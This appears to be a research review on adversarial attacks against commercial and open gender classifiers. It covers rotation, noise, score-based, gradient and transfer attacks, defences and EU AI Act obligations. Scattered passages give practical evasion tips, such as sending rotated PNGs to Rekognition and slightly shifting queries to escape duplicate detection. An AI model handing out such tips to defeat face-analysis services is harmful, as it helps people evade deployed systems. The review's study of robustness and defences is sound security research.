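- *Real-Time Rotation-Invariant Face Detection with Progressive Calibration Networks* (2018) presents a detector designed for faces at any angle. It estimates the angle in three stages, with a mean error of 8 degrees in the last, so the crop may still be tilted if no landmark alignment follows.
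- MTCNN, a common detector not designed for rotated faces, tolerated moderate rotation in *Face Detection in Camera Captured Images of Identity Documents under Challenging Conditions* (2019). The example images did not include extreme rotation.

A large rotation is therefore more likely to result in no label than a wrong one, which helps only someone who wants to avoid classification. Sending a sideways photograph to Rekognition as a PNG prevents the service from turning it upright.

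Some classifiers don't use landmark alignment. Günther, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *AFFACT*, trained a facial-attribute network on altered copies of photographs. The network needed only the detector's bounding box and was about as accurate as networks that used aligned faces. Such a network would receive a rotated face uncorrected, though training on altered copies should make small rotations less harmful. Clarifai's gender model takes faces that the customer has already cropped, so its exposure to rotation may depend on how the customer prepares them.

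Local warps are harder to undo because alignment software typically rotates, resizes and shifts the face as a whole. It can't restore a nose that an attacker has widened or a mouth moved closer to the chin. If the warp moves landmarks that the software relies on, the correction may tilt or rescale the rest of the face. But resizing can weaken a warp. A movement of 2 pixels in a face 896 pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel in a 224-pixel crop, so the attacker has to scale the warp to the size of the face. The experiments with stAdv and with landmarks did not include a commercial face service, so it is unknown how much of a warp remains in practice.

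### Rotation on commercial services

The best-known test of rotation on commercial services did not involve gender or faces. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, sent altered photographs of 100 cats to the image-labelling services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They used four transformations, each at four settings:

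- rotation by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees, with black filling the edges
- Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 to 0.20
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 1% to 4% of the values fully dark or fully bright
- removal of colour, by keeping only one colour channel or converting the picture to grey

An attack succeeded if the service's top label was anything other than "cat". Goodman and Wei report success rates for these simple transformations of 98% on Google and Clarifai, 100% on Microsoft and 54% on Amazon.

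These success rates are not for rotation alone, and the researchers attribute the rates near 100% specifically to Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. The Gaussian noise was heavy, with a standard deviation equivalent to 57 to 114 levels out of 255 if brightness was scaled from 0 to 1. Rotation was the least harmful of the four transformations on a four-class network that the researchers trained themselves. The network labelled 70% of rotated pictures correctly, compared with 60% under Gaussian noise, 50% under salt-and-pepper noise and 40% without colour.

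The smallest rotation in the test was also larger than the largest in Engstrom and colleagues' grid, so the test doesn't measure the effect of slight tilts. Microsoft's 100% figure is inflated, as in Goodman's transfer test, because the service failed on 42 of the unaltered cat images. An image-labelling service also doesn't align faces by the eyes and mouth, so its failures on rotated cats don't predict those of a gender classifier.

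No published study appears to report the accuracy of a commercial gender classifier at different angles of rotation. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) used Amazon Rekognition to label gender in search results for occupations, with an average accuracy of 79.5%. The study lists low accuracy on non-frontal faces as a known problem but does not measure it by angle. In *GenderRobustness*, Srinivasan and Musuvathi (2020) planned to test Rekognition's gender labels under changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness, but not rotation. They note that the service also returns an estimate of head pose, which a tester could use to sort photographs by angle.

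In *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*, Yang, Wang and colleagues sent rotated faces to Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Microsoft and Affectiva, but scored the services on emotion, not gender. Their method would also suit gender. They recorded missed faces separately from wrong answers, and first checked the services on 838 unaltered portraits. All the services except Affectiva found every face in those portraits.

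A similar test for gender, sending 200 portraits at 31 angles, would take 6,200 queries and cost about $6 at Clarifai's price. Testing the full grid of rotations and shifts would cost about $155.

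## Why the size of the drop depends on the attack

One attack can barely reduce a gender classifier's accuracy while another removes almost all of it, even when both change the photograph by the same amount. Accuracy falls further when the change is larger or when it is in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive. Attacks differ greatly in how well they find such directions.

### Three attacks on a linear classifier

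A 224 × 224 colour crop contains 150,528 brightness values. Treat them as a list x, with each value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b.

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The label is "female" if the score is above 0 and "male" otherwise. If an attacker adds a change δ to a woman's photograph, the score moves by

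w · δ = ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are L2 norms and θ is the angle between w and δ. For changes of the same L2 size, only the angle matters.

The gradient of this score is w, so a gradient step moves the input in the direction opposite to w. This lowers the score by ‖w‖ per unit of L2 norm, and no change of the same size can lower it more.

A random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to w. The squared cosines between w and 150,528 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a typical cosine is 1/√150,528, or about 1/388. Random noise therefore moves the score about 1/388 as far as a gradient step of the same size, and half the time in the wrong direction for the attacker.

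SimBA, which keeps only the steps that lower the returned score, falls in between. Let n be 150,528 and assume that all the weights are equally large, so each has size ‖w‖/√n. A pixel step of size e then lowers the score by e‖w‖/√n, and T kept steps lower it by T times as much. Together these steps have an L2 size of e√T, and a gradient step of that size would lower the score by e√T‖w‖. SimBA's share of the gradient effect is

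(T e ‖w‖ / √n) ÷ (e √T ‖w‖) = √(T / n).

For 1,000 kept steps this is √(1,000 / 150,528), or about 8%. With steps of 0.2, the L2 size is 6.3. If ‖w‖ is 1, the three changes compare as follows:

| Change with an L2 size of 6.3 | Share of the gradient effect | Movement of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 100% | Down 6.3 |
| SimBA, 1,000 kept pixel steps | 8% | Down 0.52 |
| Random direction | 0.26% | Up or down about 0.016 |

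Suppose this classifier correctly labels every woman in a test, with scores between 1 and 5. The gradient step flips every label to "male", while SimBA and the random change flip none.

### Where real networks differ

The calculation assumes that the score is linear with equal weights, that the classifier returns the exact score, and that no brightness value reaches the limit of black or white. It also assumes that the attacker changes a different brightness value at each step.

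SimBA picks pixels at random, so when the weights are unequal it wastes steps on unimportant pixels and its share is smaller. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 80% of the value used above, and the share falls from 8% to 6.5%.

Stepping along low-frequency directions can achieve a larger share of the gradient effect. If the broadest eighth of the waves accounts for half of ‖w‖², the typical weight on each of those waves is twice as large as under equal weights, so 1,000 steps along them achieve about 16% of the gradient effect. Real networks seem to respond more to broad patterns, as Guo and colleagues found that the score fell more steeply along waves than along single pixels.

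Their measurements also show that the network does not always behave like a linear classifier. If it did, either adding or subtracting a pattern would lower the score, unless the pattern's weight was zero. For about a quarter of the pixels, neither change lowered the score, so the score must curve within a single step along many of them.

### Several attacks on one gender classifier

No published study appears to have run SimBA, PGD and spatial attacks on the same gender classifier, commercial or open. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, by Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), came closest but did not include SimBA. They trained an open classifier on CelebA that labelled 99.7% of its test pictures correctly, then attacked 500 of those pictures with full access to the model. Their own attack used image generators to edit attributes such as glasses, age or nose shape until the gender label changed.

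| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.6% |
| Grid of rotations and shifts | 41.0% |
| PGD | 26.2% |
| Editing one attribute, best result | 14.0% |
| Editing several attributes, best result | 1.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% |

FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner shared an L-infinity budget of 1.74, the largest change that the multi-attribute edits made. The spatial grid attack had separate limits on angle and distance.

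Carlini-Wagner fooled the classifier on every picture within the same budget as PGD. PGD's failure on 26.2% of the pictures was therefore due to a weakness in its search rather than the classifier's robustness.

FGSM's result does not fit the linear calculation, because PGD could do no better than FGSM on a linear classifier, but here it lowered accuracy by 65 points more. The budget may explain part of this gap. If brightness runs from −1 to 1, a change of 1.74 equals 222 levels out of 255, and the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts how the classifier responds to a picture that different. But a step of that size would also erase most of the face, and a classifier could hardly stay 91.6% accurate on what remained. FGSM may have taken a smaller step, or the pixels may have had another scale, so its figure is the least reliable.

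### How many numbers the attack can vary

An attack that varies only k numbers can use only part of w. If those numbers control k random directions in the n-dimensional input, the attack typically achieves √(k/n) of the full gradient effect. For three random directions in a 224×224 RGB crop, that is about 0.4%.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of k, the number of directions the attack can use, on a small network that sorted artificial 10 × 10 pictures of digits into two classes. The network's accuracy fell as k increased.

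Their results on faces mostly follow the same pattern. Accuracy was 52% when the attack could edit only glasses, 35% when it could edit only age and 14% when it could edit only nose shape, but 1% to 3% when one generator could edit three attributes together. These figures contradict a sentence in the paper that describes editing a single attribute as more powerful. As with Latent-HSJA, some edits may change how a person would judge the face's gender.

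The size of the drop depends on more than the number of parameters. When the researchers chained three single-attribute generators, accuracy was 18%, higher than for nose shape alone. Rotation and shifting use only three parameters but lowered accuracy to 41%. Changing these parameters is not equivalent to taking small steps in random directions, because even a slight rotation can produce a very large L2 change.

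### Which stage fails and how testers count it

Noise or a large rotation may prevent the face detector from finding a face, rather than cause the classifier to mislabel it. The measured drop then depends on how the tester counts missed faces.

Studies treat faces that the software fails to detect in at least three ways. The Kharagpur noise audit of 2022 evidently counted them as errors. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020), which tested the Face++ and Microsoft gender classifiers on generated faces, excluded undetected faces from the calculation. *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints* (2018), which tested Face++ and two other face-matching services, counted an undetected face as a failed attack, even when the attacker only wanted to avoid recognition.

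Leaving missed faces out made little difference in the second of these studies, because the services missed only about 0.5% of the generated faces. Under heavy noise, the way missed faces are counted can make the same results look like a near-total collapse in accuracy or an attack that almost never works. In the Kharagpur audit, Amazon found 20 of the 1,600 noisy CelebSET faces. If missed faces count as errors, accuracy is at most 1.25%. If the tester leaves them out, accuracy depends on just 20 faces and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If they count as failed attacks, the attack succeeded on at most about 1.25% of the photographs.

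### What survives transfer and preprocessing

If the surrogate and the service are both linear, a gradient step computed on the surrogate changes the service's score by c times as much as a white-box step of the same length. Here c is the cosine of the angle between the two models' weight vectors.

A change to a picture that is barely enough to fool one model can fail on a slightly different one. Rozsa and colleagues took facial-attribute networks after two rounds of training and computed the smallest changes they could find that flipped a label. They then tested the same altered pictures on the fully trained versions of those networks, which had the same design and training photographs. On average, more than 30% still worked, so most may have failed.

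Pushing a picture further past the surrogate's boundary leaves a margin for differences between the surrogate and the target. In tests on object labelling, Mao and colleagues found that transfer success rose almost linearly with the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label, measured as the gap between its two highest probabilities. The gap between the network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, was a poor predictor. When they raised Carlini-Wagner's required raw gap from 60 to 200, the attack found about a quarter fewer adversarial pictures for one surrogate and did no better against Amazon. In their main comparison, they set this gap to zero, so Carlini-Wagner could stop at the surrogate's boundary, which helps explain its weak results on commercial gender services.

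The drop also depends on whether surrogate models are available. Goodman and Wei note that transfer attacks need enough open models for the task, and they found too few for pornographic and violent images. Gender classifiers are easier to attack this way because several open ones exist.

Preprocessing also weakens fine patterns more than broad ones, which probably explains why RGB noise lowered accuracy much less than newsprint did on large portraits. Jaiswal and colleagues found that gender accuracy on the portraits from India even rose by 5% under RGB noise.

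SimBA is guided by the service's own score, which already includes the effects of cropping, shrinking and compression, so it discards steps that don't survive them. This gives it an advantage over a transfer attack, which has no such feedback. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports that, in tests on a face-matching model, an attack using returned scores beat a transfer attack in most cases, but the tests don't show how much of the advantage came from preprocessing.

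### What the model met in training

A network usually learns to ignore a change only if its training pictures contain that change. Joshi and colleagues added mirrored copies of faces to their training set, but no rotated ones. CelebA's standard cropped pictures also have the eyes and mouth in nearly fixed positions, because its creators aligned them using hand-marked landmarks. If the gender classifier was trained on those pictures, few of its training faces were tilted, which would help explain why rotations and shifts reduced its accuracy to 41%.

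More training on unaltered pictures does not remove the vulnerability to attacks. The average error of Rozsa and colleagues' networks fell from 9.78% after two rounds of training to 9.20% at the end, but the number of correct labels that FGSM could imperceptibly flip rose from 6,393 to 8,345. The number for FFA, the researchers' own attack, barely changed, from 13,621 to 13,268. These totals cover 40 facial attributes, not gender alone.

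Training a network to resist one kind of image change may not help it resist another. Engstrom and colleagues found this when they rotated and shifted images of digits given to a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks.

### How far the photographs lie from the boundary

If most photographs lie just too far from the decision boundary for a weak attack to flip their labels, a slightly stronger attack can cause a sharp drop in accuracy.

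Nobody outside a vendor can measure this distance directly, but the returned confidence gives a partial indication. *GREAT Score* (2023) uses it to compare gender classification in six systems that it describes as online services. For each artificial face, its measure is

√(π/2) × (probability of the correct label − probability of the wrong label),

or zero if the system gives the wrong label. The highest possible value is about 1.25. The table gives the average over 500 faces per group.

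| System | With glasses | Without glasses | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 0.931 | 1.134 | 1.029 | 1.097 |
| ARSA Technology | 0.739 | 1.082 | 0.958 | 1.033 |
| Luxand | 0.673 | 1.010 | 0.912 | 1.091 |
| DeepFace | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| BetaFace | 0.547 | 0.973 | 0.662 | 0.950 |
| Inferdo | 0.458 | 0.669 | 0.487 | 0.707 |

All six systems scored lower on faces with glasses, so a small change to the image might flip more of those labels. But a low average can come from wrong labels as well as low confidence, and the "correct" labels came from another gender classifier, which may also make mistakes. The size of the change needed to flip a label also depends on both the system's confidence and how steeply its score changes as the image changes.

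*GREAT Score* checks its measure by running Square Attack, a score-based method, on DeepFace. With 100 queries and a budget of 2, presumably in the L2 norm, accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without, and 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The measure ranked each pair correctly but not all four groups. It scored old faces slightly higher than faces without glasses, although accuracy under attack was lower for old faces.

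This is a rare test of a gender classifier against an attack guided by the classifier's scores. The result probably describes an open model, because DeepFace is also the name of the open library used in other audits. If the researchers did attack a separate paid service, the test would be an exception, because commercial gender classifiers generally haven't been tested this way.

### When the weaker attack does more damage

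A poorly aimed change can do more damage than a well-aimed one if it is large enough. On the linear classifier, random noise with a standard deviation of σ at each brightness value has an L2 size of about σ√n and a typical cosine of 1/√n with w. It therefore moves the score by about σ‖w‖, as much as a gradient step with an L2 size of σ.

Easily visible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 (51 levels out of 255), moves the score about as far as a gradient step with an L2 size of only 0.2. Spread evenly across the image, that step changes each value by about 0.13 levels, so rounding to whole levels could erase it. Heavy noise can therefore do more damage than a very small optimised change.

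Noise is as likely to raise a linear classifier's score as to lower it, so it would flip fewer than half of the correct labels on average. When a real service loses many more than half of its correct answers to noise, something else must contribute, such as undetected faces or a shift of most scores towards one label.

Size and direction can also explain why FGSM transferred better than PGD in Mao and colleagues' tests. FGSM's change usually has a larger L2 size, and PGD's may fit the surrogate too closely. With invented cosines, the comparison could look like this:

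| | L2 size | Cosine on the surrogate | Effect on the surrogate | Cosine on the service | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66 | 0.30 | 19.8 | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| PGD | 50 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

PGD does better than FGSM on the surrogate model used to build the attack, but worse on the hidden one. FGSM's lead on the hidden model depends on the surrogate. In object labelling, it was about 7 points with ResNets and 15 with VGG networks. Attacks that take repeated steps can still transfer. *Face-Off* (2020) reports that L2 versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner fooled all three commercial face-recognition services it tested, although avoiding a face match is a different task from changing a gender label.

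A guided search can also do worse than random tries when it gets stuck. Joshi and colleagues compared their gradient-guided edits with the worst of ten random settings of the same attributes. When they edited nose shape, the guided search cut the classifier's accuracy to 14%, compared with 90% for random settings. The reverse happened with one generator that edited five attributes, where accuracy was 70.4% under the guided search and 32.8% under random settings. Engstrom and colleagues also found that random tries did better than a guided search for rotations and shifts.

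### The attack families compared

The budgets below are typical of the experiments but are not equivalent. L2 and L-infinity values use a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack family | Access needed | What changes | Typical budget | Stage affected | Targets with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and filters | None | Pixel values, at random or by a fixed rule | Filter strength, often easy to see | Detector and classifier | Commercial and open gender classifiers |
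| SimBA | Returned score | One pixel value or broad wave at a time | Steps of 0.2, often 1,000 or more queries | Mainly classifier | Open image labelling, Google's labelling service |
| Square Attack | Returned score | Square blocks of pixels | L-infinity 0.05 or L2 of 2 to 5 | Mainly classifier | Open image labelling, DeepFace's gender classifier |
| HopSkipJump and Latent-HSJA | Returned label | A blend of two faces, or a generated face | 500 to 20,000 queries | Mainly classifier | Open gender classifier, Clarifai's celebrity recogniser |
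| FGSM and PGD | Gradients | Potentially every pixel value | L-infinity 0.015 to 0.3, or L2 of 4 | Classifier | Open gender classifiers |
| Transfer attacks | A surrogate model | Pixel values | L-infinity 0.03 to 0.1 | Mainly classifier, sometimes detector | Commercial gender classifiers, image labelling and face matching |
| Rotation and shift | Returned label | Position of the whole picture | 30 degrees and 10% of the width | Detector, alignment or classifier | One open gender classifier, open image labelling |
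| Local warping | Gradients | Positions of pixels or landmarks | A penalty on uneven or large movement | Alignment and classifier | Open image labelling and face recognition |
| Attribute editing | Gradients | Glasses, age, nose shape and similar features | The generator's range | Classifier | One open gender classifier |

Papers also name attack families differently. Goodman and Wei class Gaussian noise and greyscale as spatial transformations, although neither moves any pixels.

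## What reduces the drop, and at what cost

A vendor can retrain its gender classifier so that altered photographs fool it less often, or change the service so that attackers learn less from each query. Each defence helps mainly against the kind of attack it was designed for. Most defences also make the service worse for honest customers, and this may affect some groups of people more than others.

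### Fine-tuning on noisy faces

Fine-tuning means training a finished network a little further on new pictures. If some of these are noisy but correctly labelled, the network can learn to rely less on details that noise destroys. Jaiswal and colleagues tried this on DeepFace, the open model that labelled nearly every noisy face in their cricketer audit "male". Their "one-shot fine-tuning" used only 16 portraits, one man and one woman from each of eight countries.

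The table gives accuracy on Global South players whose portraits had the weaker RGB noise.

| Further training | Women | Men | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.25% | 100% | 58.1% |
| 16 unaltered portraits | 65.83% | 95.42% | 80.6% |
| 8 unaltered, 8 noisy | 77.92% | 91.46% | 84.7% |
| 16 noisy portraits | 79.17% | 87.29% | 83.2% |
| Contrastive learning | 76.25% | 87.50% | 81.9% |

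Sixteen noisy portraits raised accuracy on women by 63 points and lowered it on men by 13. The effect on overall accuracy depends on the ratio of men to women in the photographs. Among all the Global South cricketers, men outnumber women by about nine to one, so the same change would lower overall accuracy from about 91.5% to 86.5%.

Most of the gain for women came from training on unaltered portraits, which added 50 points. This suggests that DeepFace's main problem was its tendency to label faces as male. Adding noisy portraits raised women's accuracy by another 13 points but lowered men's by 8. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that training moved the decision boundary, which corrected many women's labels and made a smaller number of men's labels wrong. The test included only 80 women from the Global South, so each figure for them has a margin of error of about 9 points.

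The last row used contrastive learning, which trains on three pictures at a time: a portrait, a noisy copy of it, and a portrait of someone of the other gender. The usual loss for such a triplet is

max(0, d(portrait, noisy copy)² − d(portrait, other person)² + γ),

where d is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of two pictures and γ is the gap that training should create. If the squared distances are 0.3 and 0.4 and γ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Training then pulls the noisy copy closer and pushes the other person away until the loss reaches zero.

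When RGB noise was stronger than in training, contrastive learning raised accuracy on Global South women to 76%, compared with 61% for one-shot training. On masked faces, however, it reached only 47.5%, while fine-tuning on unaltered portraits reached 75%. A developer therefore can't assume that training against noise also helps with masks.

The researchers did not test any of these versions against a guided attack such as PGD. A network learns little from random examples about the rare directions that such an attack searches for.

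### Training on the worst image inside the budget

Adversarial training, the standard defence against gradient attacks, uses the most damaging pictures an attack can find. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, define the adversarial risk that such a defence should reduce:

adversarial risk = probability that some x′ within distance ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

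When ε is 0, this is the ordinary error rate. Because nobody can check every x′, training works with the loss J instead. It looks for the network weights that minimise

the average, over all training photographs, of the largest J(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For each batch of photographs, the software runs PGD on the current network to find a δ that makes the loss large. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

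The three-pixel classifier from the PGD example gives the original picture of a woman an 83% probability of "female". The loss is only 0.18, so ordinary training would change the weights little. The worst picture within a budget of 5 gets 40%, a loss of 0.91, so adversarial training changes the weights more. For a linear classifier, the worst picture's score is the original score minus ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that separate men from women while keeping that sum small.

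An early experiment on gender, in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), used generated faces. The attack searched for pairs of nearly identical faces that a classifier trained on CelebA labeled differently, and the researchers trained the classifier on those pairs. After 10,000 rounds, 22% of the pairs still got different labels.

Adversarial training leaves a large drop on general images too. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models. The 98 models trained for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8 levels out of 255 averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 53.4% under attack. The most robust model dropped from 93.6% to 75.3% under attack.

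### The cost in clean accuracy

No recent study appears to measure how much adversarial training reduces a gender classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs. The closest figures come from other tasks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports the accuracy of face-recognition networks with and without adversarial training. Bunzel compared each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

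| Task | L-infinity budget, in levels out of 255 | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, FaceScrub | 8 | 3.6 points |
| Face recognition, CelebA | 8 | 7.8 points |
| Ten kinds of object, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 7.6 points on average |
| A hundred kinds of object, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 17.5 points on average |
| ImageNet | 4 | 8.5 points on average |

The CelebA comparison may exaggerate the loss, because the researchers gave the ordinary network an advantage by first training it on FaceScrub. For about half the models, Bunzel had to compare similar rather than identical designs. When he kept only exact matches, the average loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 points. *Face-Off*, an older paper, reported a loss of 11.91 points in face recognition on part of the VGGFace2 dataset, which is larger than either face loss in the table.

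The drop in accuracy is smaller on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it shrinks with fewer labels. That would favour gender classification, but training can fail even with two labels. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025), networks trained with PGD failed to learn to tell real images from generated ones. With a budget of 8 levels, their loss stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing, and smaller budgets didn't solve the problem. Detecting generated images may depend on faint traces that a small change can erase, whereas gender classifiers can also use larger features, so they may not fail in the same way.

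Defensive training usually makes a classifier less accurate, but in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), a smile classifier became better at its task after fine-tuning on faces altered to fool a gender classifier. The gender classifier did not receive this training and remained easy to fool. A vendor that sells classifiers for several attributes may therefore have to defend each one separately.

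Robustness can also conflict with fairness and privacy. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* gives an example from UTKFace in which a network trained for fairness made errors under L-infinity noise that an ordinary network withstood. A developer who retrains a model to narrow gaps between groups should then repeat the attack tests. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarially robust models leaked more private information, as did earlier work they cite.

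### Why training against faint patterns may not stop a rotation

Adversarial training covers only the pictures that its attack can produce. Suppose the attack can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change values along the hairline by 150 levels, so the network is not trained on the shifted picture, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

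*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that adversarial training can also make a network overfit to particular attacks, and recommends testing with several attacks together. The common test suite AutoAttack combines four, but RobustBench, the public ranking that Bunzel used, runs it with L2 and L-infinity budgets, so a high ranking there is not evidence that a network resists rotations. For instance, Engstrom and colleagues' L-infinity-trained digit network performed poorly under both rotations and shifts.

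Training has to include both kinds of attack to protect against both. Rotation and shifting have only three parameters, so the software can try ten random combinations for each training picture and learn from the one with the highest loss. Local warps need a separate search over the flow field or the landmarks. Each addition takes more computing time, and the network may lose more accuracy on unaltered pictures as it learns to fit all the altered ones.

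### Making queries less useful

A service can defend against SimBA and similar searches without changing the classifier, either by returning only the label or by rounding the confidence value so that the attacker can't see small improvements. The attacker can respond to rounding by taking larger steps, which make the change to the image more visible, or by switching to a label-only attack. Hiding the score doesn't prevent label-only attacks, but they needed 18 to 74 times as many queries as SimBA in Guo and colleagues' 2019 comparison on general images.

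Rounding or removing the confidence value also affects honest customers, who use it to discard doubtful labels or to set their own cut-off. A shop that only counts visitors might manage with whole percentages, but an operator that needs its "female" answers to be right 99% of the time can't choose a cut-off from labels alone.

Limiting queries per account slows an attack, but the attacker can spread the work over several accounts, or search on a surrogate model and send only the finished picture. *Face-Off* cites the price of queries and the limits on them as one reason for using surrogates. A low limit also hurts customers with large photo collections, who may ordinarily send more queries than an attack requires.

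The service can also look for near-duplicates, which SimBA sends as it searches. With a step of 0.2, the version with a pattern added and the version with it subtracted are only 0.4 apart in the L2 norm when pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Two ordinary snapshots of the same person normally differ far more. The service could store a compact fingerprint of each recent picture and block an account that sends many close matches.

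An attacker can respond by shifting or cropping each attempt slightly. A one-pixel shift across a single sharp edge can put two copies more than 15 apart in the same norm, so a detector that relies on pixel distance would miss the match. A fingerprint that ignores small shifts would catch more attempts, but it would also flag more harmless pictures, such as consecutive video frames. The vendor would also have to keep information about customers' face photographs for longer, which reduces their privacy.

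None of these measures does much against a transfer attack that sends one picture. Hiding the score doesn't affect the grid of rotations and shifts, which doesn't use scores. A strict query limit might, since the grid needs up to 775 queries.

### Refusing to answer

A service can decline to label a face when the face is blurred, very small or turned away, or when the service's confidence is low. This works against any attack that visibly damages the photograph or results in a low confidence score. It replaces wrong labels with missing ones, so a tester needs to measure coverage, the share of photographs that get an answer, as well as the accuracy of those answers.

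The FairFace results under RGB noise show the size of the trade-off between labelling more faces and making fewer errors. Microsoft labelled only 31% of the faces, and about 2% of all the photographs got a wrong label. Amazon found 89% of the faces but gave a wrong label to at least 37% of the photographs. Microsoft's missing labels came from its face detector, not from a deliberate refusal. Its result is still safer for a customer that acts on each label, but both results are poor for a customer that wants to count everyone.

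Refusal gives less protection against a guided search, because the attacker can keep changing the image until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer. The three-pixel classifier switches to "male" with a budget just above 4. If the service answers only when it is at least 90% confident, the attacker needs a budget of about 9.5, which is more than twice as large, but a patient attacker may still manage it. Someone who only wants to avoid a gender label succeeds as soon as the service refuses.

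Refusals may also affect some groups more than others. *GREAT Score* compared six gender classifiers and found that all of them scored lower on faces with glasses, so a confidence threshold would probably turn away more people who wear them. Dooley and colleagues found slightly more detection errors for darker skin and many more in dim light. Customers need coverage and accuracy figures for each group to see whom the service leaves out.

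### When the attacker changes the training data

The defences so far address photographs altered before they reach a trained classifier, but an attacker can also tamper with the training pictures. *On Adversarial Robustness of Demographic Fairness in Face Attribute Recognition* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2023) presents such an attack, designed to make a fair classifier treat men and women differently. The classifiers it tested predicted attractiveness, smiling or age rather than gender.

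The attacker takes faces from one group, such as smiling men, and uses PGD to add small changes that make them resemble another group to the network. The labels stay correct, so someone checking the dataset sees nothing wrong. After training on the poisoned set, the classifier makes more errors even on unaltered photographs of the targeted group, so the attacker needs access to the training data but not to the pictures people later submit.

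The proposed defence, robust-fair training, has an inner and an outer step, like adversarial training. The inner step alters the training faces to make the classifier as unfair as possible, and the outer step adjusts the classifier's weights while giving every demographic group equal influence.

Zeng and colleagues measured unfairness as a gap in equalised odds, which compares true and false positive rates between groups. The measure evidently adds the gaps in the two rates, giving a maximum of 2, because two of the reported values are slightly above 1. For an attractiveness classifier, the gap was 0.04 before the attack, 0.54 after it and 0.25 with the defence. Accuracy, averaged over the two labels, fell from 77.3% to 72.1% after the attack and was 75.2% with the defence.

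The defence removed about 60% of the added unfairness in that example, but it sometimes lowered accuracy. The accuracy of one age classifier trained on FairFace fell from 72.5% under attack to 66.5% with the defence. The researchers assumed the attacker knows the classifier's weights and training settings, which is unlikely for a commercial service. They didn't measure whether robust-fair training helps against photographs altered at the time of use.

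### What vendors disclose and what EU law requires

AWS and Clarifai warn about the kinds of pictures their models handle badly, but neither company appears, in its pages on gender, to report accuracy under noise, PGD or rotation, or to say whether the classifier had adversarial training. Jaiswal and colleagues write that Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ publish neither their training data nor their model designs, so outsiders can't repair the models.

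*Face-Off* tested face recognition from the same three companies over two years and found no sign of defences against adversarial pictures. That was in 2020, and the companies may have added some since. Without published figures, a customer has to run its own tests to find out.

The EU's AI Act could require more disclosure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used. Where appropriate, providers must also take steps against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which covers both kinds of attack described here. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no perturbation budget.

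Whether gender classification counts as high-risk is less clear. Under the Act, sorting people by sex based on their faces is biometric categorisation, and Annex III lists such systems as high-risk when they infer "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". EU law prohibits discrimination based on sex, so a plain reading would include gender. But recital 54, which explains the list, refers to the special categories in Article 9(1) of the EU's data protection regulation, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or gender.

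The duties for systems listed in Annex III don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules.
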